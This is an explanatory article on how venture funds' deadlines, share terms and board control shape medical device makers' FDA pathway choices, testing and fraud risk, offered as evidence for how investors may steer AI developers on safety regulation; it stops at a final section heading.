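# How investor incentives shape AI developers' approach to safety regulation

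## What do investors want, and what do safety regulators ask for?

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) spend heavily for years before they earn much, and outside investors supply most of the money. Those investors care how much they get back and when, and safety rules affect both. A rule that requires tests before a product goes on sale costs money and delays revenue, but it may also keep a careless competitor off the market or prevent an accident that would ruin the company. So it is not obvious whether investors will push the companies they own to support such rules or oppose them.

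Much of the usable evidence comes from an older industry, medical devices, where companies have raised money from professional investors for decades. For thousands of devices, the US regulator publishes how the device reached the market, which earlier device its maker compared it with, and whether the maker later recalled it. Interpreting this evidence requires some knowledge of how the investment works and what the rules require.

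### How a venture fund works

A venture fund is a pool of outside money that buys shares in young companies and sells them some years later. It is usually a limited partnership. *The Structure and Governance of Venture-Capital Organizations* (Sahlman, 1990) found that about two thirds of venture firms used this legal form. The venture capitalists who run the fund are its general partners, and they choose the companies. The limited partners provide nearly all the money. *An Introduction to Venture Capital* (Cambridge Associates, 2014) lists pension funds, endowments, wealthy individuals and a growing number of corporate and foreign investors among them.

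Limited partners commit a sum at the start, and the general partners draw on it as they find companies worth investing in. According to Cambridge Associates, the fund has invested or promised most of its money by the second or third year. It spends the remaining years building up those companies and selling them. A fund usually lasts ten years, sometimes with extensions, and must sell whatever it still owns at the end. General partners tend to start raising their next fund about halfway through, so they need results to show well before the legal deadline. General partners typically collect a yearly fee of about 2 percent of the committed money, plus about 20 percent of the profits.

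Limited partners could have invested their money elsewhere, so they care about how long a return takes as well as how large it is. Suppose a fund buys shares for $10 million and later sells them for $50 million. If it sells them after five years, the investment has earned about 38 percent a year. If it sells them after seven, the investment has earned about 26 percent a year, even though nothing went wrong with the company.

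Venture returns are also unusually uneven. A fund that puts $5 million into each of twenty companies, hoping to triple its $100 million, might see ten fail, six return what it invested, and three return three times that. Those nine bring in $75 million, so the last company has to return $225 million, or 45 times the fund's investment in it. Real funds can be about this lopsided. American Research and Development, a pioneer of venture capital, made almost half of its profits over 26 years from a $70,000 stake in the computer maker Digital Equipment, a stake that grew to be worth $355 million. A fund like this has little reason to back a company that is certain to become a decent small business.

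Venture investors keep control of their money through staged financing, releasing each round when the company reaches an agreed milestone, such as a working prototype or permission to sell. A company that misses the milestone may get worse terms, or nothing. Investors also take seats on the board. *Who Takes You to the Dance?* (Pahnke, Katila and Eisenhardt, 2015), which draws on interviews across the surgical device business, describes venture capitalists ratifying a start-up's major decisions even when they hold a minority of the shares. One serial entrepreneur said in an interview that an investor's chief concerns were the size of the request and "how do I get my money back".

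Investors normally buy preferred stock, while founders and employees hold common shares. The difference matters when the company is sold. Suppose a fund paid $10 million for preferred shares that amount to a quarter of the company, with the right to take its $10 million out first. If the company sells for $12 million, the fund takes $10 million and everyone else divides the remaining $2 million. If it sells for $100 million, the fund makes more by converting its stake into common shares and collecting $25 million. Contracts vary a good deal, but they usually mean that a mediocre sale can repay the investors in full and leave the founders with very little.

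A sale of this kind is one form of exit, the event that turns a fund's shares into cash. The other is a stock-market listing. Until an exit happens, the fund's gains exist only on paper.

### Investors on other timetables

A shareholder in a publicly traded company (one whose shares anyone can buy on a stock exchange) can sell on any trading day, so she doesn't need to arrange an exit, and no contract sets a date by which she must sell. She may still be impatient. Share prices react within minutes to a recall or a poor sales forecast, and executives who own shares notice when they do.

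Corporate investors are established companies that buy stakes in young ones, using the parent company's own money. They often want something besides a profit on the shares, such as an early look at a technology or a future supplier. Pahnke and colleagues put corporate investors' share of US venture funding at almost a third in early 2014. Government agencies also finance start-ups, usually through grants, which don't leave an investor waiting for an exit.

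Sovereign funds are long-term pools of money that governments set aside. Many invest in venture funds as limited partners, where they are subject to the same ten-year term as other investors. A sovereign fund that buys a stake directly can hold it for decades, though its government may have aims of its own, such as attracting an industry to its territory.

Any of these investors may also have little say over a company they fund. Under founder control, the founders keep most of the board seats or votes, so investors' preferences matter only to the extent that the founders need another round of funding or choose to listen.

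### What a device maker must show before sale

A government can demand proof of safety before a product goes on sale, monitor the product afterwards, and let injured people sue. US law does all three for medical devices. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates these devices and has sorted them into classes since Congress passed the Medical Device Amendments of 1976.

A device's class depends on how much control it needs. Class I devices, such as tongue depressors, need only the general controls that apply to all devices: registration, record-keeping and good manufacturing practice. Class II devices also need special controls, such as a performance standard or a patient registry. Many AI-enabled devices are in Class II (Sandalow, Adams and Loud, 2025, *FDA Oversight*). Class III covers devices that sustain life, are substantially important in preventing impairment of health, or pose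 an unreasonable risk.

A new medical device is placed in Class III by default unless the law provides an exception. The most common exception is 510(k) clearance, for which the maker must show that the device is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, an earlier device already legally on sale. According to the FDA's *The 510(k) Program* (2014), the new device must have the same intended use as the predicate. It must also have the same technological characteristics or, if these differ significantly, the differences must not raise "different questions of safety and effectiveness", and the maker must supply data showing that the device is as safe and effective as a legally marketed device.

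In the FDA's examples of this test, a knee implant with a new coating can use an older coated knee implant as its predicate because reviewers would ask the same questions about both coatings: whether the body tolerates the coating and whether the implant stays fixed. An electrical tool for dissecting embryos cannot use a mechanical one as its predicate, because heat was not a concern with the mechanical tool. A new purpose can also rule out a predicate. A probe that the FDA cleared for destroying heart tissue needs a new, independent review if its maker wants to sell it to treat atrial fibrillation, even though the technology is much the same.

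A 510(k) usually involves no human trial because the FDA relies on its earlier judgment of the predicate, so the maker of the new device mainly has to account for the differences. Congress has also told the agency to request only the minimum information needed to determine equivalence. Reviewers therefore start with a description of the design and materials, then consider laboratory bench tests and perhaps animal studies, and ask for clinical data only when that evidence isn't enough. In 2014 the FDA's Office of Device Evaluation asked for clinical data in fewer than 10 percent of 510(k)s. How reassuring the result is depends on how well the predicate was tested.

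Some devices have no predicate. If the risk is low to moderate, the maker can file a De Novo request. *De Novo Pre-Submission Meetings* (2023), from SEED, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) office that advises small companies, describes this as a standalone determination. The maker has to show that the available controls give reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness, and that the probable benefits outweigh the probable risks. When the FDA grants a request, it creates a new device type and, according to its *De Novo Classification Request*, publishes a summary of the evidence. The device can then serve as a predicate, so competitors with a device of the same type may use the 510(k), which the FDA's *Medical Device De Novo Classification Process* (2021) calls "less burdensome". They compare their devices with the first one, whose maker paid for the original evidence.

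High-risk medical devices generally need premarket approval, which the FDA's *Premarket Approval (PMA)* page describes as its most stringent application. The maker must submit laboratory studies and clinical investigations, including tabulated data on every subject, and the evidence cannot rely on any earlier product.

The table compares the routes. The review targets and application counts come from the FDA's *Medical Device User Fee Amendments* report for fiscal 2025. The fees, in force since October 2026, come from the FDA's *Medical Device User Fee Amendments (MDUFA)* schedule.

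| | 510(k) clearance | De Novo | Premarket approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| For | Devices with a predicate, mostly Class II | New types of low-to-moderate risk | Class III |
| The maker shows | Substantial equivalence | Safety and effectiveness, given suitable controls | Safety and effectiveness, independently |
| Clinical data | Usually none | Where relevant | Required |
| FDA's target for a decision | 90 days | 150 days | 180 days, or 320 with an advisory committee |
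| Standard fee | $28,653 | $191,020 | $636,732 |
| Small-business fee | $7,163 | $47,755 | $159,183 |
| Applications, fiscal 2025 | 4,151 | 69 | 90, including major supplements |

The targets count only the days the FDA spends reviewing an application, not the time a company takes to answer the agency's questions. Total time, which includes both, averaged 139 days for 510(k)s from fiscal 2024 and 302 days for premarket approvals from fiscal 2023, by the FDA's figures. Neither number includes the testing before an application, which can take most of the time and money. The small-business discount matters for start-ups. In fiscal 2025, 51 percent of 510(k) applicants and 81 percent of De Novo applicants qualified for small-business status, according to the FDA's *Medical Device User Fee Amendments FY2028-2032 (MDUFA VI)* fact sheet.

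### After the sale, and in court

A maker's duties continue after it gets permission to sell. Sandalow and colleagues explain that makers of AI-enabled devices, for example, have to watch for falling accuracy and unexpected outputs in real use. Makers can also file a plan of future software changes with the original application and make those changes later without a new review.

When a medical device turns out to break the rules, the remedy is a recall. The FDA's *What is a Medical Device Recall?* defines a recall as either a removal or a correction, and a correction may be a new label, an adjusted setting or an inspection. Patients often keep a recalled implant because taking it out may be riskier than leaving it in.

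The FDA classifies each recall by how dangerous the product is. A Class I product has a reasonable chance of causing serious health problems or death. A Class II product may cause a temporary or reversible problem, or has a slight chance of causing a serious one, and a Class III product is unlikely to cause harm. This numbering is the reverse of the one for device classes, where Class III is the highest risk. Companies start almost all recalls themselves, though the FDA can order one. A company has 10 working days to report a correction or removal that concerns a risk to health, according to the FDA's *Recalls, Corrections and Removals (Devices)*.

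A patient can also sue a manufacturer over an injury caused by a faulty design, a manufacturing error or a missing warning. The company's legal exposure depends partly on its route to market. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that premarket approval blocks many suits under state law, while its earlier decision in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996) left makers of 510(k) devices largely open to them. Either way, a company can pay out only what it has, and its shareholders ordinarily lose no more than they invested.

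### One device, from founding to clearance

Two hypothetical engineers start a company to make an adhesive patch that records the heartbeat for two weeks. A venture fund in its second year invests $2 million. The engineers build prototypes and bench-test them, which mostly falls outside FDA oversight. Meanwhile, they search the agency's public databases and find a wearable heart monitor already on sale that looks like a good predicate.

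Next, the company asks the FDA for a pre-submission meeting. NIH SEED's *Regulatory Knowledge Guide for Therapeutic Devices* (2023) advises asking whether the agency agrees that a particular device is a suitable predicate, rather than asking it to name one. About two months later, the company gets a written answer and has an hour to discuss it. The FDA's agreement is a milestone, so the fund and a second investor put in another $10 million.

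Once the design is final, the engineers run the tests for the FDA submission. With an ethics board's approval, healthy volunteers wear the patch and the older monitor at the same time, and the recordings match. NIH SEED notes that direct comparison like this is often cheaper than producing a new body of evidence. In its third year, the company pays $7,163 and files a 510(k). The FDA clears the patch less than five months later. Three years after that, a large manufacturer buys the company, and the fund gets its cash in its seventh or eighth year.

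Now suppose the founders had wanted the patch to predict heart attacks, and that no device on the market did this. The hardware could be identical, but the company would have no predicate, so it would need at least a De Novo request and very likely a trial with hundreds of patients. The extra two or three years would delay the exit until near the end of the fund's term. However, the patch might also be worth far more to patients and to a buyer.

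Suppose the cleared patch misses a dangerous heart rhythm in a bus driver, who faints at the wheel and crashes. The passengers never bought anything from the company and own none of its shares. Unless they can trace the crash to the patch and win in court, the company pays them nothing. This is external harm, meaning damage to people who are neither the company's owners nor its customers, and for which the company does not pay. A stricter testing rule might have spared the passengers, but the fund would have borne the delay.

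But if the patch had failed in its first month on sale, no manufacturer would have bought the company, and the fund would have wished for the longer trial. A rule that takes time and money can therefore look to investors like a waste of two years or like useful insurance, depending on whom a failure hurts and whether it comes to light before they sell.

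## How do investors change what a company does?

Investors can change a company's behavior in three ways. They can make delay expensive, because they need their money back by a certain date. They can make gambles attractive, because the owners collect the gains from a success while other people bear part of the loss from a failure. And they can overrule the founders. The first two mostly push a company to sell its product sooner and test it less. The effect of the third is harder to predict, since an investor can hurry the founders or hold them back.

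### What a year costs

A fund that triples its money on a device company in five years earns 24.6 percent a year. If a longer safety trial delays the sale by a year and the price stays the same, the fund earns 20.1 percent a year. To still earn 24.6 percent, it would have to sell for 3.74 times its original investment, so the extra year of testing has to raise the company's price by about a quarter.

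Some testing might do that, if buyers will pay more for a device that comes with good patient data. But a test can also be worth doing because it prevents injuries that people would never have traced to the device, and buyers don't pay extra for that benefit.

A delay matters more to a fund that is nearer the end of its term. A fund in its third year can wait for a trial to finish and still sell well before its term ends, while a fund in its ninth year may have to sell before the results come in.

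### Who bears the loss

Suppose a company can launch a product today or spend another year testing it. If it launches today, the product is equally likely to succeed, making the company worth $300 million, or fail, leaving it worth nothing. A failure would also do $200 million of damage to people who never dealt with the company. If the company waits, it will find and fix any fault but lose part of the market to a rival, and it will certainly be worth $130 million.

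| $ million | Company's owners | Outsiders | Society as a whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch today, product works | 300 | 0 | 300 |
| Launch today, product fails | 0 | −200 | −200 |
| Launch today, on average | 150 | −100 | 50 |
| Wait | 130 | 0 | 130 |

The investors prefer to launch because launching is worth $150 million to them and waiting is worth $130 million. Society would do better if they waited, since waiting is worth $130 million to society and launching only $50 million. Nobody in this example wants to hurt anyone. The investors leave the $200 million out of their calculation because they will never have to pay it. The victims could sue, but if the product fails, the company will have no money left to pay them.

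A founder might still take the certain $130 million, since she has only one company. A fund with stakes in twenty companies can expect the good and bad results to roughly average out, so certainty is worth less to it.

The disagreement doesn't depend on these exact numbers. With everything else unchanged, the investors prefer to launch whenever a success would make the company worth more than $260 million, but society benefits only if a success would be worth more than $460 million. Between those figures, the investors prefer a launch that would leave society worse off.

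So far all the owners have held the same kind of share. Suppose instead that a fund paid $100 million for preferred shares that amount to half the company. If the company waits and then sells for $130 million, the fund gets its $100 million back first and the founders get the remaining $30 million. If the company launches and succeeds, the fund converts its shares to common stock and each side gets $150 million, so launching is worth $75 million to each side on average. The founders therefore want to launch, while the fund wants to wait.

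If the fund had paid only $20 million for the same half, it would convert in either case and would prefer to launch (75 against 65). So an investor who already has a lot of money in a company can be the cautious one. The fund's managers may feel differently, because they take a share of its profits, and a sale that only returns its $100 million produces none.

### Who decides

Venture capitalists have several ways to influence a company besides funding its next round. According to Pahnke and colleagues, a venture capitalist typically oversees only 6 to 12 companies, prefers them to be within driving distance, and often meets the founders every week. Venture investors also commonly replace a founder with a professional chief executive once product development is well under way.

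An investor with this much access can insist that the company show a working product by the next board meeting. The investor can also ask to see the test results and withhold money until they look right. Who holds this power varies among AI developers, as it does among device makers, so we need evidence to tell whether investors more often use it to demand a product quickly or to check the test results.

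### Do funds act as if time matters?

A fund with little time left has a reason to prefer older companies, because they are easier to sell for what they are worth. Its deadline wouldn't affect what it buys if it could sell a half-finished company to a more patient owner at a fair price. Barrot (2014), in *Investor Horizon and the Life Cycle of Innovative Firms*, points out that this works only if the buyer can judge the company's worth. The people inside a young company know far more about it than anyone outside, but that gap narrows as the company gets older and its results become visible.

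Barrot tested this on 3,435 North American venture funds, which made 46,673 first investments in companies between 1980 and 2010. Funds past their third year picked companies that were, on average, 3.5 years older than those picked by younger funds and 9 percentage points less likely to be at the earliest stages of development. Some funds simply prefer mature companies, so Barrot also compared each fund with itself at different ages. The companies a fund picked in about its fourth year were 8 to 16 percent older than those it picked in about its first, depending on the controls.

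Corporate investors and "evergreen" funds, which reinvest their proceeds instead of paying them out, don't usually face a deadline. When Barrot ran the same test on them, the fund's age made no difference. This is good evidence that the deadline matters, rather than a general tendency of investors to get more conservative over time.

Barrot also found that companies backed by funds early in their terms increased their patenting faster, by 17 to 25 percent for the same three-year difference in fund age. This could mean that patient funds help companies invent things, or that they buy younger companies, which are still building up their patents.

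These results concern which companies a fund picks, and avoiding a company with four years of trials ahead doesn't make that company skip any of them. Still, a founder who needs money has a reason to propose the kind of product that funds will back. Barrot cites a 2011 survey by the National Venture Capital Association, the US industry's trade group, in which close to 40 percent of venture firms reported moving investments away from companies working on illnesses such as cancer, diabetes and heart disease because FDA approval took so long. The group's members would gain from faster approval, so the figure deserves some caution, but it fits the pattern in Barrot's data.

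Venture funds closer to their deadline appear to be less involved in the start-ups they newly back. In *The Lifecycle of Venture Capital Funds*, Haran Rosen, Montag and colleagues (2025) studied 1,043 investments in Israeli start-ups that were raising their first outside money, each from a single venture fund. With each additional year of the fund's age, a start-up's chance of eventually being sold or listed fell by as much as 5 percentage points, from an average of 23.5 percent. Each extra year was also associated with 27 percent fewer follow-on investments from the same fund and a lower chance that the fund took a board seat. Part of the difference probably comes from the founders, because those who had started companies before tended to end up with younger funds.

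Barrot, by contrast, found that investments made late in a fund's life were slightly more likely to end in a sale or listing, at least for experienced investors. The two results are compatible because the older funds in Barrot's study had switched to more mature companies, while Haran Rosen and colleagues looked only at brand-new ones. For a brand-new company, taking money from an aging fund may mean less supervision, whether good or bad.

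### Selling in a hurry

The deadline is easiest to see when a fund sells a company. *Conflicting Fiduciary Duties and Fire Sales of VC-backed Start-ups* (Bian, Li and Nigro, 2022) studies acquisitions of venture-backed companies and, allowing for the usual extensions, treats age 12 as the point when a fund is under the most pressure. By that age, the median fund has paid out 93 percent of the cash it will ever return. Funds between ages 11 and 13 sold companies for almost 30 percent less than funds of other ages got for comparable companies. For sales two years away from age 12, the discount was about 16 percent.

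A fund earning 24.6 percent a year loses about as much by selling at a 30 percent discount as by waiting an extra year and a half for the full price, so a seller who accepts that discount is very eager to sell quickly.

Bian and colleagues can't completely rule out that the companies funds sell when they are 12 years old are cheap because funds sell their best companies first. However, the discount stayed about the same when the researchers accounted for the companies' revenues, and investors had valued the late-sold companies much like the others at earlier funding rounds. The buyers' share prices also rose more than usual when they bought from a fund under pressure, which suggests that the companies were worth more than the buyers paid.

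The founders and employees bear much of this cost, because the fund is paid first. In 2013, a court in Delaware, the state where most venture-backed companies incorporate, ruled in *In re Trados* that a company's board must put the interests of common shareholders first. After the ruling, founders could credibly threaten to sue over a rushed sale. Bian and colleagues found that funds near the end of their lives became less likely to rush sales and took longer to return cash to their limited partners.

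After the ruling, US venture funds also shrank compared with funds elsewhere, and US start-ups raised less money. A court can evidently weaken the effect of a fund's deadline, but some investors respond by investing less. Bian and colleagues measured the prices and timing of sales, so we don't know whether companies sold in a rush had also rushed their testing.

### What long trials do to cancer research

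If delay is expensive, we would expect companies to avoid projects that require long tests, even when those projects would do a lot of good. This is hard to check, because nobody keeps a list of the products that companies decided not to develop. It is easier to check in cancer research, because doctors sort patients by the type and stage of their cancer, so a researcher can count the trials for each group and see which groups companies neglect. The length of a trial is also fairly predictable, because a drug maker usually has to show that patients live longer, which takes many years when the patients have a mild form of the disease.

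*Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (Budish, Roin and Williams, 2015) compares two prostate cancer trials. A private company paid for a 3-year trial of a drug for patients whose cancer had spread. The US government's National Cancer Institute paid for an 18-year trial of a treatment for patients with early, localized cancer.

The totals show the same pattern. Between 1973 and 2011, researchers registered 17,679 trials for patients with recurrent cancer, who usually don't have long to live. There were 6,083 trials for patients with localized cancer and only 523 for cancer prevention.

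Budish and colleagues used leukemias and other blood cancers to test whether early cancers attract less research because they are harder to treat or because there are fewer good ideas for preventing them. For blood cancers, the FDA accepts surrogate endpoints, which are early signs such as blood cell counts that stand in for survival, so a trial can be short even if patients live for a long time. Among these cancers, the ones with longer survival did not attract less research, so a shortage of ideas is unlikely to explain the general pattern.

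Society also has good reason to prefer quick projects, since a treatment that arrives in 3 years helps people sooner than one that arrives in 18. So Budish and colleagues compared private trials with publicly funded ones. Both kinds became rarer as their expected length grew, but the drop was clearly steeper for private trials. All six of the drugs and other products that the FDA had approved to prevent cancer relied on either surrogate endpoints or public money. The researchers estimate that long development times led to the loss of about 890,000 years of life among Americans diagnosed with cancer in 2003 alone.

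Budish and colleagues can't tell how much of this is due to impatient investors, because patents would lead even a perfectly patient company to prefer shorter trials. A US patent lasts 20 years from filing, and drug companies usually file when they discover the drug. A 3-year trial therefore leaves about 17 years to sell the drug without competition, while an 18-year trial leaves about 2, plus any extension the law allows.

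Going public frees a company from its venture fund's deadline, but its new shareholders may be no more patient. *Innovation Strategy of Private Firms* compared the patents of publicly traded and privately held companies from 1997 to 2008. The publicly traded companies relied more on their existing knowledge and were less likely to enter new fields of technology. The evidence suggested that stock-market investors' shorter horizons were a key reason.

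Companies in the cancer data mostly avoided products that needed long trials, rather than cheating on the trials. A regulator who demands years of testing for one kind of product should therefore expect fewer products of that kind and more of whatever is quicker to test. A shorter test can help, but only if it measures the right thing. Budish and colleagues mention PSA, a protein whose level in the blood rises with the extent of prostate cancer. PSA doesn't cause the cancer to progress, so a drug could lower it without helping patients live longer.

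### What investors did for surgical device makers

Cancer trials show which projects companies choose, but not what happens inside a company after a particular investor arrives. Pahnke and colleagues come closer to showing that by following all 198 US ventures that set out to make devices for minimally invasive surgery, in which surgeons operate through tiny incisions. Their data cover 1986 to 2007, when the ventures obtained 2,647 patents and 931 FDA approvals, including clearances.

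Good investors may simply pick good companies. To separate picking from helping, Pahnke and colleagues matched each venture that got a certain kind of funding with one that didn't but was in the same region, dated from the same year and had a similar patent record. They then compared how the two ventures in each pair changed after the investment. The table converts their regression results into ratios, where 1 means no effect.

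| Source of money | Matched pairs | Effect on patents | Effect on FDA approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venture fund | 36 | None detectable (1.2) | Large increase (10.8) |
| Corporate investor | 66 | None detectable (0.8) | None detectable (1.1) |
| National Institutes of Health | 17 | Decrease (0.4) | None detectable (1.0) |

So venture funds helped companies get products onto the market but did not, on average, help them invent more. The most prominent funds helped with both. Companies backed by a top-30 fund went on to obtain about twice as many patents and 2.7 times as many approvals as those backed by other venture investors.

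The figure of 10.8 is very imprecise, with a margin of error from about 1.4 to more than 80. The estimates suggest that funded ventures kept getting approvals at close to their earlier rate after the investment, while approvals at the matched ventures nearly stopped. This might mean that investors rushed products out, but it fits at least as well with investors helping companies maintain their pace when similar companies faltered.

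Pahnke and colleagues' interviews support both readings. One entrepreneur said it can take years of exploring hospitals to learn where a new tool is most useful, and that a company spending $3 million a month of its investors' money can't do that. An engineer recalled that the venture capitalists on his board changed their minds about the product every other month. He enjoyed filling in exciting new features, but said "I never had to do the real work." On the other hand, an entrepreneur who needed someone to run regulatory and quality affairs could ask a venture capitalist for a list of good candidates, and other kinds of investor were much less useful for this.

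The main weakness for judging safety is that success is measured by FDA approval, which shows that a product reached the market. About 98 percent of these approvals were 510(k) clearances, which rarely require a human trial. The measure doesn't distinguish companies that got to market quickly because they were well organized from those that did so because they did the minimum of testing.

### When investors hold founders back

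So far, investors have mostly been the impatient party, but there is also substantial evidence that companies behave worse when investors have less control. *Venture Fraud* (Dyck, Fang and colleagues, 2026) collected 614 cases in which a venture-backed US company founded since 2000 faced allegations of fraud. The cases came from regulators' actions, criminal prosecutions, news reports and private lawsuits, including some that courts had dismissed, often on procedural grounds.

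The researchers then followed nearly 79,000 venture-backed companies year by year to see which ones committed fraud. Companies whose founders and executives controlled the board were 88 percent more likely to start committing fraud than companies where investors held or shared control. Fraud was rare in both groups. In an average year, about 7 companies in 10,000 began a fraud that later came to light. The pattern held when the researchers compared each company with itself at different times, so dishonest founders being good at keeping control doesn't fully explain it.

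Fraud was also more likely where there were other signs of weak supervision. A company in which investors owned 10 percent more of the shares was 22 percent less likely to begin a fraud, but each additional investor raised the chance by about 8 percent. An investor with a small stake has little reason to spend weeks checking the accounts, and can hope that one of the others will do it. Together, these features of a company's ownership and contracts explained 5.6 times as much of the variation in fraud as the founders' age, sex, education and experience did.

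Investors were also less careful when they were competing to invest. Companies that raised their first round when investors were paying high prices for similar companies were more likely to commit fraud later. A one-standard-deviation increase in those prices was associated with a 27 percent higher rate of fraud.

Dyck and colleagues found that venture-backed companies commit more fraud than other companies, the opposite of what one would expect if investors keep founders honest. They studied 4,094 companies that listed on the stock market between 2002 and 2024, because newly listed companies all face similar disclosure rules and similar scrutiny from lawyers. Of the venture-backed companies, 8.6 percent faced a class action (a lawsuit on behalf of many shareholders at once) over events in the first two years after listing, compared with 3.4 percent of the others. After allowing for industry,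 year, size and growth, the gap was still 4.4 percentage points, or 54 percent of the average rate.

These findings can both be true because the result about boards compares venture-backed companies with each other, while the result about lawsuits compares them with other companies. For example, if 4 in 100 ordinary companies faced a suit, along with 5 in 100 venture-backed companies whose investors control the board and 9 in 100 whose founders do, investor control would cut the risk by almost half. But if the two kinds of board were equally common, venture-backed companies as a group would still have a rate of 7 in 100, well above that of ordinary companies.

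There are good reasons to think that venture funding makes fraud more likely. Venture investors pay high prices for companies because they expect very fast growth, and a founder who can't deliver it may be tempted to fake it. In the data on start-ups, higher valuations strongly predicted fraud. Investors have also given up much of the control that might have helped them catch it. According to earlier research cited by Dyck and colleagues, venture capitalists controlled 60 percent of boards after the second funding round in 2003, but only 25 percent in 2013. The timing fits fairly well, since the gap in lawsuits between venture-backed and other companies appears only from 2013 to 2023.

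The contracts matter as well. In a small minority of funding rounds, investors get the right to take out more than they put in before anyone else is paid. Dyck and colleagues found more fraud at companies with such terms. This fits the example of the invented company, since founders who would receive little from a mediocre result have little to lose by gambling on a great one.

Some investors may not mind founder fraud much. A fund that relies on one enormous success can afford to lose what it invested in a few frauds, and close supervision might drive away the most sought-after founders. Dyck and colleagues found that founders accused of fraud later started new venture-backed companies about as often as similar founders who had not been accused.

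This evidence is all correlational, as Dyck and colleagues acknowledge. Founders in great demand can bargain for both control of the board and a high valuation, so it is hard to know which one leads to trouble. Investors who control a board might also quietly fire a dishonest founder, in which case some frauds at those companies would never reach court.

### Why fraud is a poor guide to unsafe products

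An investor who prevents fraud may not prevent dangerous products. Fraud and dangerous products sometimes occur together, as they did at Theranos, the blood-testing company that misled both investors and patients. But most of the cases that Dyck and colleagues collected are about money. Investors were victims in 89 percent of the cases brought by the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, and the general public in only 6.5 percent. In criminal prosecutions, the figures were 69 percent and 22 percent.

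Investors have a strong reason to stop a founder from lying to them, because their own money is at risk, but much less reason to stop a product from hurting strangers. A founder with full control might be more careful than her investors if she cares about her patients and no one can fire her for spending another year on tests. The research on fraud can't show how common such founders are.

A company can also sell something dangerous without deceiving anyone. The founders of the invented company could give their investors a full and honest report, including the 50% chance of failure and the $200 million of damage to outsiders. If the investors all held ordinary shares, they could still vote to launch.

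## Do investors steer device firms toward the easier regulatory pathway?

Nearly every AI-enabled medical device on the US market was cleared through the 510(k) pathway, which relies on similarity to a device already legally on the market and usually requires no human trial. Alshahrani (2026), in *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, counted 1,614 authorizations on the FDA's list of these devices up to June 2026. Of these, 1,553 (96.2 percent) were 510(k) clearances, 40 were De Novo grants and 21 were premarket approvals. The 510(k) share has grown over time. The two slower routes accounted for 11 of 42 authorizations before 2016, but only 28 of 977 since the start of 2023.

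We would expect this if investors with a deadline were choosing the route, but also if they had no influence at all, because the 510(k) dominates among medical devices generally. Chen (2026), a regulatory consultant, puts the 2025 totals for all medical devices at 3,238 clearances, 27 De Novo grants and 41 new premarket approvals, a 510(k) share of 98 percent. So AI devices are, if anything, slightly less likely than other devices to take the easier route.

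### What a follower saves

The best argument that investors matter starts from how much a company gains by letting another go first. After a De Novo grant, followers can use the 510(k), and Alshahrani found that 22 of the 40 grants for AI devices opened categories that later received 181 clearances in total. The busiest category began in 2018 with software that alerts a stroke team when a brain scan seems to show a blocked artery, and another 85 clearances followed from 27 groups of manufacturers. Of the 19 grants made before 2023, 16 have at least one follower, so a company that pays for the original evidence should expect competitors within a few years.

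Going first is slower even when later companies have to use the same route. Stern (2017), in *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty*, found that on the premarket approval route, the first company in a new device category spent 34 percent longer in review than the next one, a difference of 7.2 months. For the fund in the earlier example, which triples its money in five years, that delay would cut the yearly return from 24.6 to 21.7 percent. Stern estimates that the delay costs a company at least 7 percent of the total expense of bringing a high-risk device to market.

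The unfamiliarity of the technology explains little of why reviewers are slow with pioneers. *Essays in the Economics of Health Care* (Stern, 2014), which includes an earlier version of the study, gives the example of implanted defibrillators, which correct dangerous heart rhythms with an electric pulse. The FDA approved the first one in 1984. From 1997 it put some redesigned models, such as those with two electrodes in the heart instead of one, into new categories. The first device in each new category still took longer, although reviewers had known the technology for years.

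The lack of an agreed list of what an application should contain seems to slow reviewers down. The FDA received its first application for a drug-coated stent (a small tube that holds an artery open) in 2002, but didn't publish its criteria for judging them until 2008, after it had approved four. Stern looked at nine kinds of device for which the agency published criteria late, and found that approval times then fell by about 40 percent, or 6.1 months. So the FDA could remove much of the extra delay that pioneers face without asking for less evidence.

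Companies short of money seem to avoid the penalty by following. Among heart and blood vessel devices, financially constrained companies made up a 25 to 52 percent smaller share of pioneers than of followers, depending on how Stern defined them. This fits the idea that the cost of delay decides who goes first, but it doesn't show that investors insist on following. A company that couldn't raise enough money to go first looks the same in these data as one whose investors told it not to try, and having more investors would have helped the company that couldn't raise enough.

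### What each route costs

Most estimates of the cost of each route trace back to one survey. *FDA Impact on U.S. Medical Technology Innovation* (Makower, Meer and Denend, 2010) collected answers from 204 US device companies, most of them small and venture-backed.

| Average reported by companies | 510(k) clearance | Premarket approval |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost from concept to permission to sell | $31 million | $94 million |
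| Part of that cost tied to the FDA | $24 million | $75 million |
| Time from first contact with the FDA | 31 months | 54 months |
| Time from first contact in Europe | 7 months | 11 months |

The 31-month figure comes from only 15 companies that consulted the FDA before applying. Most 510(k) applicants don't consult it first, and the average time from first filing to clearance was 10 months.

Investors and device makers paid for this survey. Its sponsors included the National Venture Capital Association, several device industry groups and the venture firm NEA, where Makower was a venture partner. He also headed a device company. The survey was meant to inform reviews of device regulation then under way, and its sponsors stood to gain from showing that FDA regulation was expensive. About 31 percent of one trade group's members took part, as did about 17 percent of the companies that venture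 firms could have reached. Makower and colleagues acknowledge that companies with a grievance may have been more likely to answer. They also think the $31 million figure reflects unusually ambitious 510(k) devices that needed clinical data. The accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers checked the data and calculations, but not the survey's design.

The gap between the two routes is more believable than either total, since companies on both routes had the same reason to complain. A threefold difference in spending greatly affects a fund's return. Makower and colleagues report that about half of device company exits with a known price were below $100 million. A company that sells for $100 million has $69 million of gain to share if it spent $31 million, but only $6 million if it spent $94 million. David Cassak, an industry analyst they interviewed, described innovators and investors looking at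 the pathway for a useful technology and concluding that "we just can't even take a chance on it."

A harder route can still be worth the money. Mark Carol, a consultant writing for the Focused Ultrasound Foundation, warns that a company that saves money early with a 510(k) may later find that insurers won't pay for the device, and that a premarket approval would have served it better. He adds that money spent before a product reaches the market is the most expensive, because investors demand the highest return on it. An investor who plans to sell the company soon after clearance has less reason to worry about insurance coverage, unless the buyer takes it into account.

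### Are investors the reason?

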